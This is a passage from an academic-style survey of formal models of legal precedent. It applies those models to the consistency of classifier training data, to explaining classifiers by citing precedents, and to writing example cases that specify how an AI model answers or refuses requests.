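| Overrules | Restrained, risk | Passenger wins because it is restrained | Restrained over risk |

The first three decisions only add priorities. Overruling removes one, and deleting the crocodile case may not be enough. Suppose a court had already followed the crocodile case in a dispute about a restrained assistance dog. That decision also ranks risk above restrained, so the case base would still be inconsistent. Whoever maintains the case base has to find every decision that implies the rejected priority.

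The second row shows how following a precedent can change the law. The court could have distinguished the crocodile case because of the assistance animal, but it chose not to, and later courts can no longer do so. Horty and Bench-Capon make this point in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* and credit it to Lamond. In their abstract example, a court holds that one defendant factor outweighs plaintiff factors 1, 2 and 4. A later court applies the same rule to a case with plaintiff factors 5 and 6. The rule hasn't changed, but the defendant's factor now also outranks 5 and 6 together.

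It is therefore a mistake to leave a case out of the case base just because the court applied an existing rule. Leaving it out is safe only if the court gave the same reason as in the earlier case and the losing side had no factor that the earlier loser lacked.

### How a line of cases develops

Over a long series of decisions, courts may also change their explanation of the old ones. Henderson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Describing the Development of Case Law*, build on Levi's idea that courts create a rule, refine it, and replace it when it breaks down. They illustrate this with an invented welfare benefit for people whom society does not expect to work. These are most of their cases:

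| Claimant | Decision | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 4 | Pay | Pay children |
| Aged 40 | Refuse | Pay only children |
| Aged 17 | Pay | Pay only minors |
| Aged 90 | Pay | Pay the elderly too |
| Aged 67 | Pay | "Elderly" means of pensionable age |
| Aged 20, in full-time education | Pay | Exception for students |
| Aged 35, in full-time education | Refuse | Pay only people outside working age or in continuing full-time education |
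| Aged 70, in prison | Refuse | Exception for prisoners |
| Aged 80, lived abroad for 75 years | Refuse | Exception for long absence |

Different arguments dominate at different stages. Early on, the parties argue about who belongs in the class, until the courts settle on a clear boundary such as "minor". The parties then argue for exceptions, often by warning that too many people would otherwise qualify. When there are many exceptions, someone proposes a simpler rule based on what the separate groups have in common. The single rule about working age comes from such an argument, but after a decision to pay a 16-year-old, Henderson and Bench-Capon replace it with one rule for the young and another for the old.

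In this process, the reasons change but the outcomes stay the same. The four-year-old first qualified as a child and later as someone below working age. The basic reason model cannot represent this change because it keeps the reason the original court gave.

The law can also change without a court decision. The UK lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970. If it lowered the age again to 16, the rule about minors would no longer cover a 17-year-old like the claimant who won. Someone updating the model would notice this only if they had recorded the claimant's age, and not just that he was a minor.

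Henderson and Bench-Capon prefer the rule that fits the most precedents. If two rules fit equally well, the judge has to choose on other grounds, such as a change in social attitudes. Their account is therefore better at explaining past changes in the law than at predicting the next one, and an invented series of cases cannot test it. They also apply it to real cases, including American decisions on warrantless searches of luggage in cars. Courts appeared to allow evidence from such searches, then exclude it, then allow it again, although the judges in the majority claimed that the decisions were consistent.

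### Precedents that weaken before anyone overrules them

Berman and Hafner, who had criticized HYPO for ignoring the purposes of the law, turned to how the law changes over time in a 1995 paper. In *Accommodating Change*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say the paper is about how doctrine evolves in response to new cases and as social values change. Berman and Hafner looked for signs that a precedent was weakening and might soon cease to apply. Horty and Bench-Capon connect the "red flag" cases that Berman and Hafner discussed with the last stage of Levi's cycle, when a rule is about to break down.

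The cases came from New York, where courts had traditionally applied the law of the place where an accident happened. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a New York passenger sued her New York driver over a crash in Ontario, where the law barred such claims. New York's highest court applied New York law and let her sue. It gave more weight to which place had the stronger interest in the dispute than to the predictability of the old rule.

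The airline example shows how a shift like this can fail to appear in the priorities among factors. Suppose a court follows the crocodile case and lets an airline refuse a restrained assistance dog because of the risk. The court thereby ranks the value of safety above the value of access for disabled people. Over the next 20 years, courts decide several disputes about passengers' wheelchairs and medical equipment, each time ranking access above safety.

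None of these cases involves an animal, so they don't contradict any priority among the animal factors, and under the reason model the next owner of such a dog must still lose. But a ranking of values drawn from the recent decisions contradicts the dog case, so a lawyer should expect a court able to overrule it to consider doing so. A program could flag old precedents whose value rankings conflict with those of newer decisions, but it should not delete them, because grouping factors by value is crude and courts may have good reasons to treat animals differently from wheelchairs.

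A lower court in the United States may not disregard a Supreme Court precedent because it predicts that the Court will overrule it. According to Broughton, it was once unclear whether a federal appeals court had to follow a precedent that it was reasonably sure the current justices would overrule. In *Rodriguez de Quijas* (1989), the Supreme Court held that lower courts must follow its precedents until it overrules them itself.

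### Lower courts face a stricter test

Broughton argues that American courts also treat their own precedents differently from those of higher courts when overruling is not at issue. A court may distinguish its own precedent, roughly as Horty's models allow, but it must apply a higher court's rule whenever the rule's conditions are met.

His example of a court distinguishing its own precedent is *New York v. Quarles* (1984). Police chased an armed man through a supermarket, handcuffed him, and asked where his gun was before reading him his rights. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) would have barred the use of his answer at trial, but the Supreme Court added an exception for questions needed to protect people from immediate danger. The narrowed rule still supported the outcome in *Miranda*, where police had questioned the suspect at a station and nobody was in immediate danger.

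Lower courts can't overrule a higher court's precedents. In *Thurston Motor Lines v. Jordan K. Rand* (1983), a federal appeals court tried to distinguish a Supreme Court precedent about unpaid freight charges, and the Supreme Court reversed.

The four factors in the airline example allow 16 fact situations. If a court made the crocodile decision itself, the reason model requires it to decide for the airline in the 4 situations with a risk and no assistance animal. If a higher court made the decision, Broughton's account requires a decision for the airline in all 8 situations with a risk. The same precedent binds different courts to different degrees, so a program needs the deciding court as an input.

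Broughton bases this account on how judges describe their duties and criticize each other, not on patterns of decisions. He also assumes that a precedent's rule is always clear. When it isn't, a lower court may be able to avoid the precedent by reading it narrowly, and the difference between the two tests shrinks.

### Settling conflicts by rank and date

Di Florio and colleagues record the court and the date of every case, and use them to work out which precedents still bind. They model the civil courts of England and Wales, with the Supreme Court at the top, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the county courts. Their method has four steps:

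1. Find the earlier cases that apply to the new one on their facts. The method allows any test of relevance, and their example uses the result model's.
2. Keep those from courts whose decisions bind the court now deciding.
3. Remove precedents that a court with the power to do so has overruled. Also remove the deciding court's own *per incuriam* precedents, that is, those it decided in ignorance of binding authority.
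4. If the remaining precedents conflict, follow the highest court, and among its decisions the most recent.

Their abstract example becomes concrete with the factors from Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, plus bribery. The cases are in order of date:

| Case | Court | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
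| 1 | Supreme Court | security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Court of Appeal | security measures, bribed | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | Plaintiff |
| 3 | Supreme Court, able to overrule itself | security measures, bribed | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | Defendant |
| 4 | Court of Appeal | security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | Plaintiff |
| 5 | Court of Appeal | security measures, deceived | reverse-engineerable | Defendant |
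| New | High Court | security measures, deceived | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | ? |

Cases 1 and 4 apply to the new case and favor the plaintiff, since she has everything those plaintiffs had and also the deception. Case 5 applies and favors the defendant, since he has everything the defendant in Case 5 had and also the disclosure. Case 2 doesn't apply because nobody bribed the new plaintiff's employee. Case 3 doesn't apply because the new plaintiff has deception in her favor and the losing plaintiff in Case 3 did not.

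Case 3 overruled Case 1 because the plaintiff in Case 3 had a stronger case than the plaintiff in Case 1 and still lost. Case 4 was decided *per incuriam* because Case 3 required the Court of Appeal to decide for the defendant. In Case 5, the Court of Appeal was free to disregard its own mistake in Case 4, so Case 5 is sound.

The High Court, however, cannot disregard Case 4, because a lower court must follow even a mistaken decision of a higher one. Cases 4 and 5 therefore both bind it. Since both come from the Court of Appeal, the High Court follows the later one, Case 5, and the defendant wins.

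The sound decision prevails here only because it came last. If the Court of Appeal had decided Case 5 before Case 4, the High Court would have had to follow Case 4 and decide for the plaintiff. The Court of Appeal could then disregard Case 4 and reach the opposite result on the same facts. Di Florio and colleagues proved that when all the decisions have different dates and the result model determines relevance, a conflict between two precedents from the highest court remaining always includes at least one *per incuriam* decision. Following the latest decision is justified on the ground that courts adapt to social, political and economic change, but the latest decision may be the mistaken one.

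They also proved that the rule gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the deciding precedents have the same date. Two decisions made in the same week can count as simultaneous, because neither court could have read the other's reasons.

The 2025 model adds that a decision made *per incuriam* cannot validly overrule a precedent. If the Court of Appeal overrules a High Court decision in ignorance of a Supreme Court precedent, the High Court decision regains its force. A court makes no mistake when it departs from a precedent that another court has already validly overruled.

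Both models infer whether a court overruled a precedent from facts, outcomes, courts and dates, so they can miss an explicit overruling. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against gay sex and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), which had upheld a Georgia law against sodomy. The Court could instead have distinguished *Bowers*, because the Georgia law also covered heterosexual couples. If the factor list includes that difference, *Bowers* doesn't apply to *Lawrence* under the result model's test, and the program leaves *Bowers* in force.

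### What to record with each case

Each of these methods needs more than the factors and the outcome:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The facts behind each factor, such as a claimant's age | The definition of a factor can change |
| The reason the court gave, and any later restatement of it | Distinguishing depends on the reason, and later courts may reinterpret it |
| The court, and its powers at the time | The House of Lords could not overrule its own decisions before 1966 |
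| The date, including when the court published its reasons | A court cannot follow a decision it could not have read |
| The earlier cases it followed, distinguished or expressly overruled | Facts and outcomes do not always reveal this |
| Its current status, when that changed, and which decision changed it | A later finding may restore an overruled precedent |

The maintainer should mark overruled cases as no longer binding but keep them on file, because whether a court in 1990 ignored binding authority depends on which precedents were in force in 1990, including those that other courts have since overruled.

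## Applying precedent models to training data and classifier explanations

Most machine learning classifiers learn from a table in which each row lists the features of a person or thing and a label, such as "reoffended" or "did not reoffend". Each row pairs facts with an outcome, as a court decision does. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) treats the classifier as the court and the rows as precedents. The result model fits such data directly because it needs only facts and outcomes, whereas the reason model also needs the reason for each outcome, which the table doesn't record.

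### Testing every row against the others

The test has three steps:

1. Choose the features that describe each row, and delete duplicate rows.
2. Decide, for each feature, which values favor which label.
3. For each row, check whether any other row forces the same label, and whether any other row forces the opposite one.

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate this with six invented offenders, on the assumption that youth and prior offenses both point to a higher risk of reoffending:

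| Age | Prior offenses | Label | Another row forces the same label | Another row forces the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | Low risk | No | No |
| 35 | 5 | Low risk | No | Yes |
| 45 | 4 | Low risk | Yes | No |
| 30 | 2 | High risk | No | No |
| 35 | 7 | High risk | Yes | No |
| 40 | 3 | High risk | No | Yes |

The 35-year-old with five priors is younger and has more priors than the 40-year-old, but only the 40-year-old got the high-risk label, so the two rows conflict.

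The data then require a high-risk label for a new person aged 24 with ten priors, so a low-risk output from the classifier contradicts the data. For a 45-year-old with seven priors, the data permit either output. For a 38-year-old with four priors, the two conflicting rows require opposite labels, so any output contradicts one of the rows.

Van Woerkom and colleagues call a row a landmark if no other row forces its label. The table has four landmarks. They proved that the landmarks alone force everything the whole dataset forces, because for any other row, some landmark with the same label forces everything that row does. Someone who wants to know what thousands of rows require therefore needs to read only the landmarks, which are often very few.

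### Choosing the directions

The second step can rely on experts or published research. It is well established, for example, that people become less likely to reoffend as they age. Alternatively, a program can infer the directions from the data. In an early version of this approach, published in 2022, Prakken and Rosa Ratsma used correlations. If a feature and a label rise together, higher values of the feature favor that label.

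Van Woerkom and colleagues prefer logistic regression, which fits a weight to every feature at once, partly because correlations work badly for categories with few members. In a dataset about reoffending, 28% of the Asian people and 40% of the Caucasian people reoffended, but the correlations ranked Caucasian as the lowest-risk value and Asian a little over halfway up. This happened because only 0.4% of the people were Asian, and the correlation for such a small group must be close to zero.

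They ran the test on several datasets. Where a cell in the table below has two numbers, the first is based on directions from correlations and the second on directions from logistic regression. The share of rows whose label is forced by another row follows from the number of landmarks.

| Dataset | Rows | Landmarks | Rows whose label another row forces | Rows in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,010 | 1,259 / 6,009 | 82% / 14% | 41% / 4% |
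| University admission | 500 | 41 / 90 | 92% / 82% | 20% / 9% |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 23 / 23 | Over 99% | 1% / 0% |
| Reoffending | 5,873 | 88 | 99% | 92% |
| Reoffending, age and priors only | 1,342 | 12 | 99% | 96% |
| Age and priors, labeled by a rule | 907 | 6 | 99% | 0% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 98% | 1% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 634 / 462 | Over 99% | 29% / 52% |
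| Welfare benefit, four features | 32,876 | 10 / 5 | Over 99% | 33% / 34% |

Logistic regression reduced the conflicts in the first three datasets, which van Woerkom and colleagues take as a sign that it is the better method. The phone company result doesn't clearly support this. Conflicts fell from 41% to 4%, but the share of rows whose labels are forced by another row also fell, from 82% to 14%. A dataset in which no row forced any other would have no conflicts, so a low conflict rate means little unless many rows force each other's labels. Forcing can become rare when two features rise and fall together and the regression gives them opposite directions. A row that is stronger on one feature is then usually weaker on the other, so few pairs of rows are comparable.

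### Conflicts from features without a fixed direction

The welfare dataset is fictional. A pensioner can claim the cost of visiting a spouse in a hospital, provided that the hospital is nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. A long distance therefore helps claims for visiting out-patients and hurts claims for visiting in-patients. The correlation for distance was 0.001 and the regression weight was −0.01. Both are practically zero, but they happen to have opposite signs, which accounts for the gap between 29% and 52% in the table.

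In the version with four features (age, sex, type of patient and distance), a third of all rows are in conflict. These include every eligible claimant, because one ineligible claimant forces the label "ineligible" for every possible combination of values. When van Woerkom and colleagues instead removed sex, type and distance from the full dataset and relabeled the claimants by the remaining conditions, the conflicts disappeared.

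A logic solver then searched for combinations of values that the remaining 96,348 rows left undecided, labelled each one by the rule, and added it to the data. It stopped when no combination was left undecided, and 19 landmarks were enough to settle every possible claim.

The Dutch tort law data contain a milder example. In the rule that produced the labels, breaking a statute helps to establish that someone must pay for damage, but it rules out liability if the statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. Only about 1% of the rows conflict.

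### Conflicts from labels that record events

The reoffending data come from COMPAS, the risk-scoring program, and cover people in Broward County, Florida. The news organization ProPublica obtained and published them. In this first test, the labels record whether each person reoffended within two years, not the program's scores.

Two landmarks contradict the labels of 4,061 people, three-quarters of all those in conflict. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 priors who spent 70 days in jail after a felony charge and did not reoffend. The other is a 49-year-old woman with no priors and no jail time who was charged with a misdemeanor and reoffended. Nearly everyone looks less risky than the man or riskier than the woman. His case forces "did not reoffend" for 69% of the rows, and hers forces "reoffended" for 85%.

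Van Woerkom and colleagues explain that reoffending doesn't follow precedent. When an older woman with a clean record commits a crime, that has little bearing on what anyone else will do. These outcomes are also hard to predict with other methods. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023), decision trees were right about 67% of the time on this dataset, and classifiers based on case-based argumentation were right about 66% of the time.

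To check their explanation, van Woerkom and colleagues replaced the labels with those of a simple rule that another research group had extracted from the same data. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and anyone with more than three priors. The relabeled data had six landmarks and no conflicts. There could be no conflicts, because under that rule being younger or having more priors never lowers the prediction. The result confirms that the test can detect an *a fortiori* rule when there is one, but it is not evidence that real risk assessors follow such a rule.

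They also suggest reading the share of consistent rows as a measure of how well a straight line separates the two labels. That reading is too strict. Under the rule, a 20-year-old with no priors is high risk, a 24-year-old with three is low risk, and a 68-year-old with four is high risk. The labels are consistent, but no straight line separates them, because four years of age would have to outweigh three priors while one prior outweighed 44 years.

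### Conflicts from missing inputs

In their 2024 analysis of COMPAS, van Woerkom and colleagues tested the program's own scores. Since these are points on a scale, past cases limit a new score to a range instead of forcing a single outcome. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one prior scored 5, and a 20-year-old man with four priors scored 8. A 25-year-old woman with two priors must then score between 5 and 8.

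The developers describe the risk scores as largely based on regression models. One score is a weighted sum of factors such as age and history of violence, and a weighted sum always obeys the *a fortiori* principle. But at most 14% of the 11,671 rows were consistent for any of the three risk scores, and usually far fewer. This is probably because ProPublica's public records request did not produce the information about work, education and drug use that the program relies on.

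A second test supports this. COMPAS also recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores, which the dataset does include. With risk scores on the ten-point scale, these recommendations were 100% consistent. When van Woerkom and colleagues used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead, consistency fell to 72%, presumably because each label grouped together people with different scores.

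Those figures used directions that the researchers set by hand, so that a higher risk always supports closer supervision. When they inferred the directions by linear regression, the 100% fell to 22% and the 72% to 0%. The regression must have reversed at least one direction that nobody would dispute. Anyone who finds a high conflict rate should therefore check the directions before drawing conclusions about the labels.

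### What precedents require of a classifier

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, make the connection in the other direction by translating precedents into statements about a classifier, using a logic designed for classifiers. Their classifier gives every possible fact situation one of three answers: plaintiff, defendant or undecided. It must meet a condition they call two-way monotonicity, which is the result model's *a fortiori* test applied to the classifier's own answers.

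In the result model, a precedent requires the classifier to give the precedent's facts the same outcome. The reason model first removes the factors that favored the winner but weren't part of the court's reason, so the deception case requires the answer "plaintiff" for its facts even when the security measures are absent.

Liu and colleagues proved that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier of this kind can satisfy all the requirements together. The deception case and the disclosure case conflict in the reason model. They require opposite answers for the facts of the disclosure case, so no classifier can satisfy both.

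The translation also lets us apply methods for explaining classifiers to precedents. One method is to find a smallest set of facts that guarantees an answer. Suppose a classifier follows the deception case and the bribery case, and answers "undecided" wherever they leave the court free. If there was deception and the product cannot be reverse-engineered, the classifier answers "plaintiff" whatever the other four factors are. A lawyer who cites only the deception case leaves the second fact unstated.

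An ordinary neural network is not guaranteed to meet the monotonicity condition. It may rate one person as high risk and a younger person with more priors as low risk. Anyone who can query the network can look for such pairs without knowing how it works internally.

### Defending an output by citing a row

With machine learning, these models are most often used to explain the output of a classifier whose inner workings are unknown or too complicated to follow. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, summarizes the method he and Ratsma developed. If a training row forces the output, the program shows that row. Otherwise it cites a similar row with the same outcome and deals with the differences using the moves CATO taught law students.

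His example is a company that wants to predict which customers will leave:

1. The program predicts that John will stay, because Maria stayed and both of them recently visited the website.
2. An objector replies that Maria had also downloaded software and John hadn't, and that John ignored the last mailing.
3. The program answers that John downloaded a brochure, so he showed an interest in the products as Maria did. He also contacted the help desk, so he stayed in touch despite ignoring the mailing.

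The first, simpler kind of explanation is available more often in some datasets than in others. If a classifier reproduces the labels, the program could cite a row with no relevant differences for over 99% of the mushrooms. It could do so for 82% of the phone company's customers with one set of directions and 14% with the other.

For everyone else, the explanation depends on which features may substitute for others. Someone has to specify that downloading a brochure can stand in for downloading software, and the more substitutions they allow, the more outputs the program can defend, including wrong ones. Running the same dialogue for the opposite output would be a useful check. If the program can argue about equally well that John will leave, its defense of the original prediction has little value.

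### Whether a citation explains the output

The main objection is that this method shows that someone could defend an output, but not how the classifier produced it. Suppose a network rates a 24-year-old with ten priors as high risk because of his postcode. The program can still accurately cite a 30-year-old with five priors who got the same label, but that explanation leaves out the postcode, which was the real reason for the rating.

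Defenders of the method accept part of this. Van Woerkom and colleagues classify it as post hoc explanation, which assumes little or no access to how the system works. They note that people are used to reasoning from examples, and that training examples are real evidence because they are usually the standard the classifier is supposed to meet. They also describe the theory as a way to study how systems draw on their training data "or should draw on them". On this view, a citation is like a written judgment, which has to justify the decision regardless of how the judge reached it.

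That reply is persuasive when the data force a single outcome, because any classifier consistent with how others were rated would also have rated the 24-year-old high-risk. He may still want to know about the postcode, because it could affect other people whose outcomes the data leave open.

The reply fails when the data conflict. In the reoffending data, 92% of the people match precedents for both labels. For these people, a program could justify either prediction by citing someone with no relevant difference from them, so the citation gives them no reason to accept the prediction.

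Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest inferring the directions of the features from the classifier's outputs instead of from the labels, because an explanation of a classifier should reflect what the classifier treats as favorable. This would show when a classifier treats old age as a sign of risk, for example, but not when it relies on a feature missing from the description.

The abstract of van Woerkom's doctoral thesis (2025) presents the COMPAS study as showing that the theory can contribute to transparency. The study revealed problems in the dataset, but not how COMPAS calculates a score.

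Trevor Bench-Capon raises a different problem in *Explaining Legal Decisions Using IRAC*. A citation that compares whole cases may rely on similarities that had nothing to do with the decisive question. (IRAC stands for issue, rule, application and conclusion, a structure that American law schools teach.) A program could support Boeing's win by citing *Trandes*, since both plaintiffs had taken security measures, obtained a nondisclosure agreement and disclosed information to outsiders. But these shared factors don't show why each plaintiff won. Trandes had given out a single demonstration disk, in confidence, and the court considered this too little to destroy secrecy. Boeing had disclosed much more and was protected by the recipients' promises.

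Bench-Capon's remedy is to identify the issue that decided a case and explain only that issue. This works for court opinions, where judges discuss the issues. A row of training data does not identify any issues, so someone would have to add a structure of issues to the features.

### Letting the precedents decide

The objection about hidden reasoning does not apply if the program decides directly from the precedents, without a classifier. Prakken reports a student project by Joep Nouwens for the Dutch office that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. The office did not want machine learning because it considered such methods neither transparent nor explainable.

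Nouwens had 15,843 past cases with 123 dimensions, such as eyesight and epileptic attacks, and used 80% of them as precedents and the rest as a test. He compared four ways of predicting the decision:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Copy the most similar past case, by a numerical measure of similarity | 92% |
| Follow the precedents, and answer "fit" when they don't settle the case | 70% |
| Follow the precedents, and answer "unfit" when they don't settle the case | 64% |
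| Follow the precedents, and copy the most similar case when they don't settle it | 91% |

These figures also show roughly what share of the cases the precedents settled. In every case they left open, exactly one of the two fixed answers is right, so if they had settled nothing, the second and third scores would add up to 100%. The scores add up to 134%, so the precedents settled at least 34% of the cases. The last method's total error rate was only 9%, so the settled share is at most about 52%.

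Adding precedential constraint did not make the predictions more accurate, but in a third to a half of the cases it would let the office show an applicant an earlier decision with no relevant differences from his own case. In the other cases, the program would have to fall back on a similarity score, which doesn't account for which side a difference favors.

Prakken warns against treating accuracy as proof that such a program reasons correctly about the law. He thinks this inference holds only if the program and the human decision-makers apply the same knowledge and reason with it in the same way.

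## Stating what behavior examples commit an AI system to

A developer can deliberately write precedents for an AI system's behavior by describing requests and stating how the system should respond to each. Most rows in a training table, by contrast, record what happened or what somebody decided, and nobody chose them to settle future questions.

The usual alternative to behavior examples is a list of principles, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a language model. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges and argues that principles alone leave too much undecided. A model told to be "just" takes the word's meaning from its training data, and nobody can predict what it will do in a new situation. Worked examples narrow the possibilities, but how much depends on how a new request must relate to the old ones.

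### Proposals for specifying behavior by cases

In 2022, Canavotto and Horty suggested that machines could acquire norms the way common law courts develop them, and they based this proposal on a formal model of constraint. According to Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, norms acquired this way grow piecemeal, many people can contribute, and each decision responds to particular circumstances. Her example is a robot childminder. In a household like Jack and Jo's, the parents would not have to write a complete set of rules for the robot, because their decisions about Emma and Max would constrain it as they constrain Jack.

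Horty also leads a project called AXAIS with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. According to the Vienna research fund WWTF, the project aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

The other proposals borrow the idea of precedent without a formal model. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe how to collect cases, using requests for legal advice as their example:

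1. They gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. One asks what legal strategy a mobile game company should have if it sells its users' data.
2. They held six workshops with 20 legal experts, who discussed which of five responses would be appropriate: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer or a follow-up question. The experts also named the features that affected their choice, such as whether minors play the games.
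3. GPT-4 writes variants of a question that differ in one feature. In one variant the company's advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company.
4. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response is, and correct variants that make no sense.

This produces requests with judgments attached, but no test of what those judgments require in a new case. The experts' features would also need more work before a formal model could use them. "Nature of data", for example, is a topic to consider, and the model would need to specify which kinds of data favor which response.

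*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses past decisions to decide new cases. For each new case, its program retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A person or a language model marks which of these are precedents, and the most common outcome among the precedents becomes the decision. The outcome of the most similar case breaks ties.

Chen and Zhang compared this with giving people or GPT-4 Turbo written rules. For three Reddit forums, the task was to match the moderators' decisions to keep or remove comments. For two groups of people who had seen toxic posts, the task was to match each group's average toxicity rating on a five-point scale. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules.

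| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Has seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, although some of the samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments.

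Chen and Zhang call their precedents binding because the marked cases determine the decision. Precedents are binding in a different sense in the result and reason models. Suppose moderators removed a comment that insulted one person, and a new comment insults two people but is otherwise the same. The result model requires them to remove the new comment. Chen and Zhang's method would keep it if most of the marked cases were comments that moderators had kept. A precedent outside the 15 retrieved cases has no effect, however closely it applies. The experiment shows that similar cases help to predict a group's decisions, but not what those decisions require. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that they reduce legal reasoning to selecting cases, and that lawyers use precedents in more specific ways.

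Caputo identifies the same gap in this line of work. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and case-based alignment does not yet specify which similarities matter. He calls for formal work on this question that draws on law. He also worries that a model could work out the relevant features for itself only if it had examples covering almost every possibility, and nobody could write that many.

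The formal models provide part of what Caputo asks for, since their lists of factors specify which similarities matter. He would probably object to the lists, because he criticizes Feng and colleagues for letting experts choose the features before the public has any say. But the public could help write the lists, since the models don't require experts to do it.

### A constructed example

Suppose a developer is writing examples for an assistant that answers questions about what is toxic to animals. (This example is invented, and a real list would be longer.) Three factors favor answering:

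- **role**: the user claims a relevant profession
- **public**: the information is publicly available
- **safety**: the user gives a safety purpose

Three favor refusing:

- **intent**: the user states an intent to harm
- **minor**: the user appears to be a minor
- **detail**: the user asks for detailed instructions or amounts

The developer starts with two examples. In the first, a vet asks for the exact amounts at which common foods become dangerous to dogs. Handbooks list these amounts. In the second, a vet says he wants to kill his neighbor's dog and asks which of his drugs to use.

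| | For answering | For refusing | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | role, public | detail | Answer | public |
| Example 2 | role | intent | Refuse | intent |

Under the reason model, Example 1 commits the assistant to answering every request for public information unless the user states an intent to harm or appears to be a minor. The user doesn't have to be a vet, because the developer's reason did not mention that role. Example 2 commits the assistant to refusing whenever the user states an intent to harm, unless the information is public or the user gives a safety purpose. Each example settles 8 fact situations, so together they settle 16 of the 64 possible with six factors.

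Suppose a user says he wants to make his neighbor's dog sick and asks which common foods are toxic to dogs. Example 1 doesn't settle this case because the user has stated his intent, and Example 2 doesn't settle it because the information is public. The assistant can answer or refuse without contradicting either example.

That conclusion depends on reading the examples as the reason model does. Other readings give quite different commitments:

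| Reading of the two examples | Must answer | Must refuse | Must do both | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They cover only requests with exactly the same factors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 62 |
| Result model | 4 | 8 | 0 | 52 |
| Reason model | 8 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Each reason is a rule without exceptions | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Under the last reading, the rules contradict each other in 16 situations, including the question about toxic foods. Anyone who publishes examples alongside principles should say which reading applies, because otherwise two careful readers can disagree about most requests.

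The reason model is a sensible default because it extends the examples beyond exact repeats and still allows exceptions. Alexander and Sherwin's case for rules without exceptions is stronger where a wrong exception would be disastrous and nobody trusts the system to recognize a good one. A developer can state a few rules of this kind separately from the examples.

### Choosing the next example

To build up the set, the developer can repeat these steps:

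1. Write down the factors, the response and the reason for each example.
2. Compare every pair of examples with opposite responses. They conflict if each one's reason is present in the other's request.
3. List the situations that the examples leave undecided.
4. Write an example that settles as many of these as possible, provided that the developer is confident about the response.

The question about toxic foods is the obvious third example. Either refusing it because of the intent or answering it because the information is public would raise the number of settled situations from 16 to 20.

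Deciding a harder request settles more. Suppose a vet who has said that she wants to poison her neighbor's dog asks which common foods are toxic to dogs, explaining that she wants to keep them away from her own. All three factors for answering are present, and only her intent counts against it. If the developer decides that the assistant should refuse because of the intent, then intent outweighs all three factors together, and the number rises to 40. If the developer decides that it should answer because of the safety purpose, the number rises only to 22.

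The grid shows the situations after a refusal. A means the assistant must answer, R means it must refuse because of Example 2, and r marks the refusals that Example 3 adds. A dot means the situation is undecided.

| For answering | none | detail | minor | minor, detail | intent | intent, detail | intent, minor | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | · | · | · | · | R | R | R | R |
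| role | · | · | · | · | R | R | R | R |
| safety | · | · | · | · | r | r | r | r |
| role, safety | · | · | · | · | r | r | r | r |
| public | A | A | · | · | r | r | r | r |
| role, public | A | A | · | · | r | r | r | r |
| public, safety | A | A | · | · | r | r | r | r |
| all three | A | A | · | · | r | r | r | r |

Four of the dots are in the first column, where no factor counts against answering. The reason model has no default response, so it leaves a request undecided even when none of the six factors is present. The developer probably wants the assistant to answer these requests and should say so.

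Sixteen of the other dots involve an apparent minor who has stated no intent to harm. The developer could settle all of them, raising the total to 56, with an example that has every factor except intent and in which the assistant refuses because the user appears to be a minor. But the assistant would then also have to refuse a child who asks whether it is dangerous that their dog has just eaten chocolate. That child's question is a better example, and the assistant should answer it because the information is public and serves safety. This raises the total only to 42, but the response is clearly right.

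So the count is useful for finding questions to think about but is a poor guide to the answers. A developer with records of real requests can also weight the undecided situations by how often they occur and how much harm a wrong response could do.

The consistency check becomes more useful as more people write examples. Suppose a colleague who hasn't seen Example 3 writes an example in which the assistant answers the man who wants to make his neighbor's dog sick, because the information is public. The first two examples allowed this choice, but it conflicts with Example 3, since the vet's question also concerned public information and the man also states an intent to harm. The developer then has to look for the cause of the conflict, as with conflicting court decisions.

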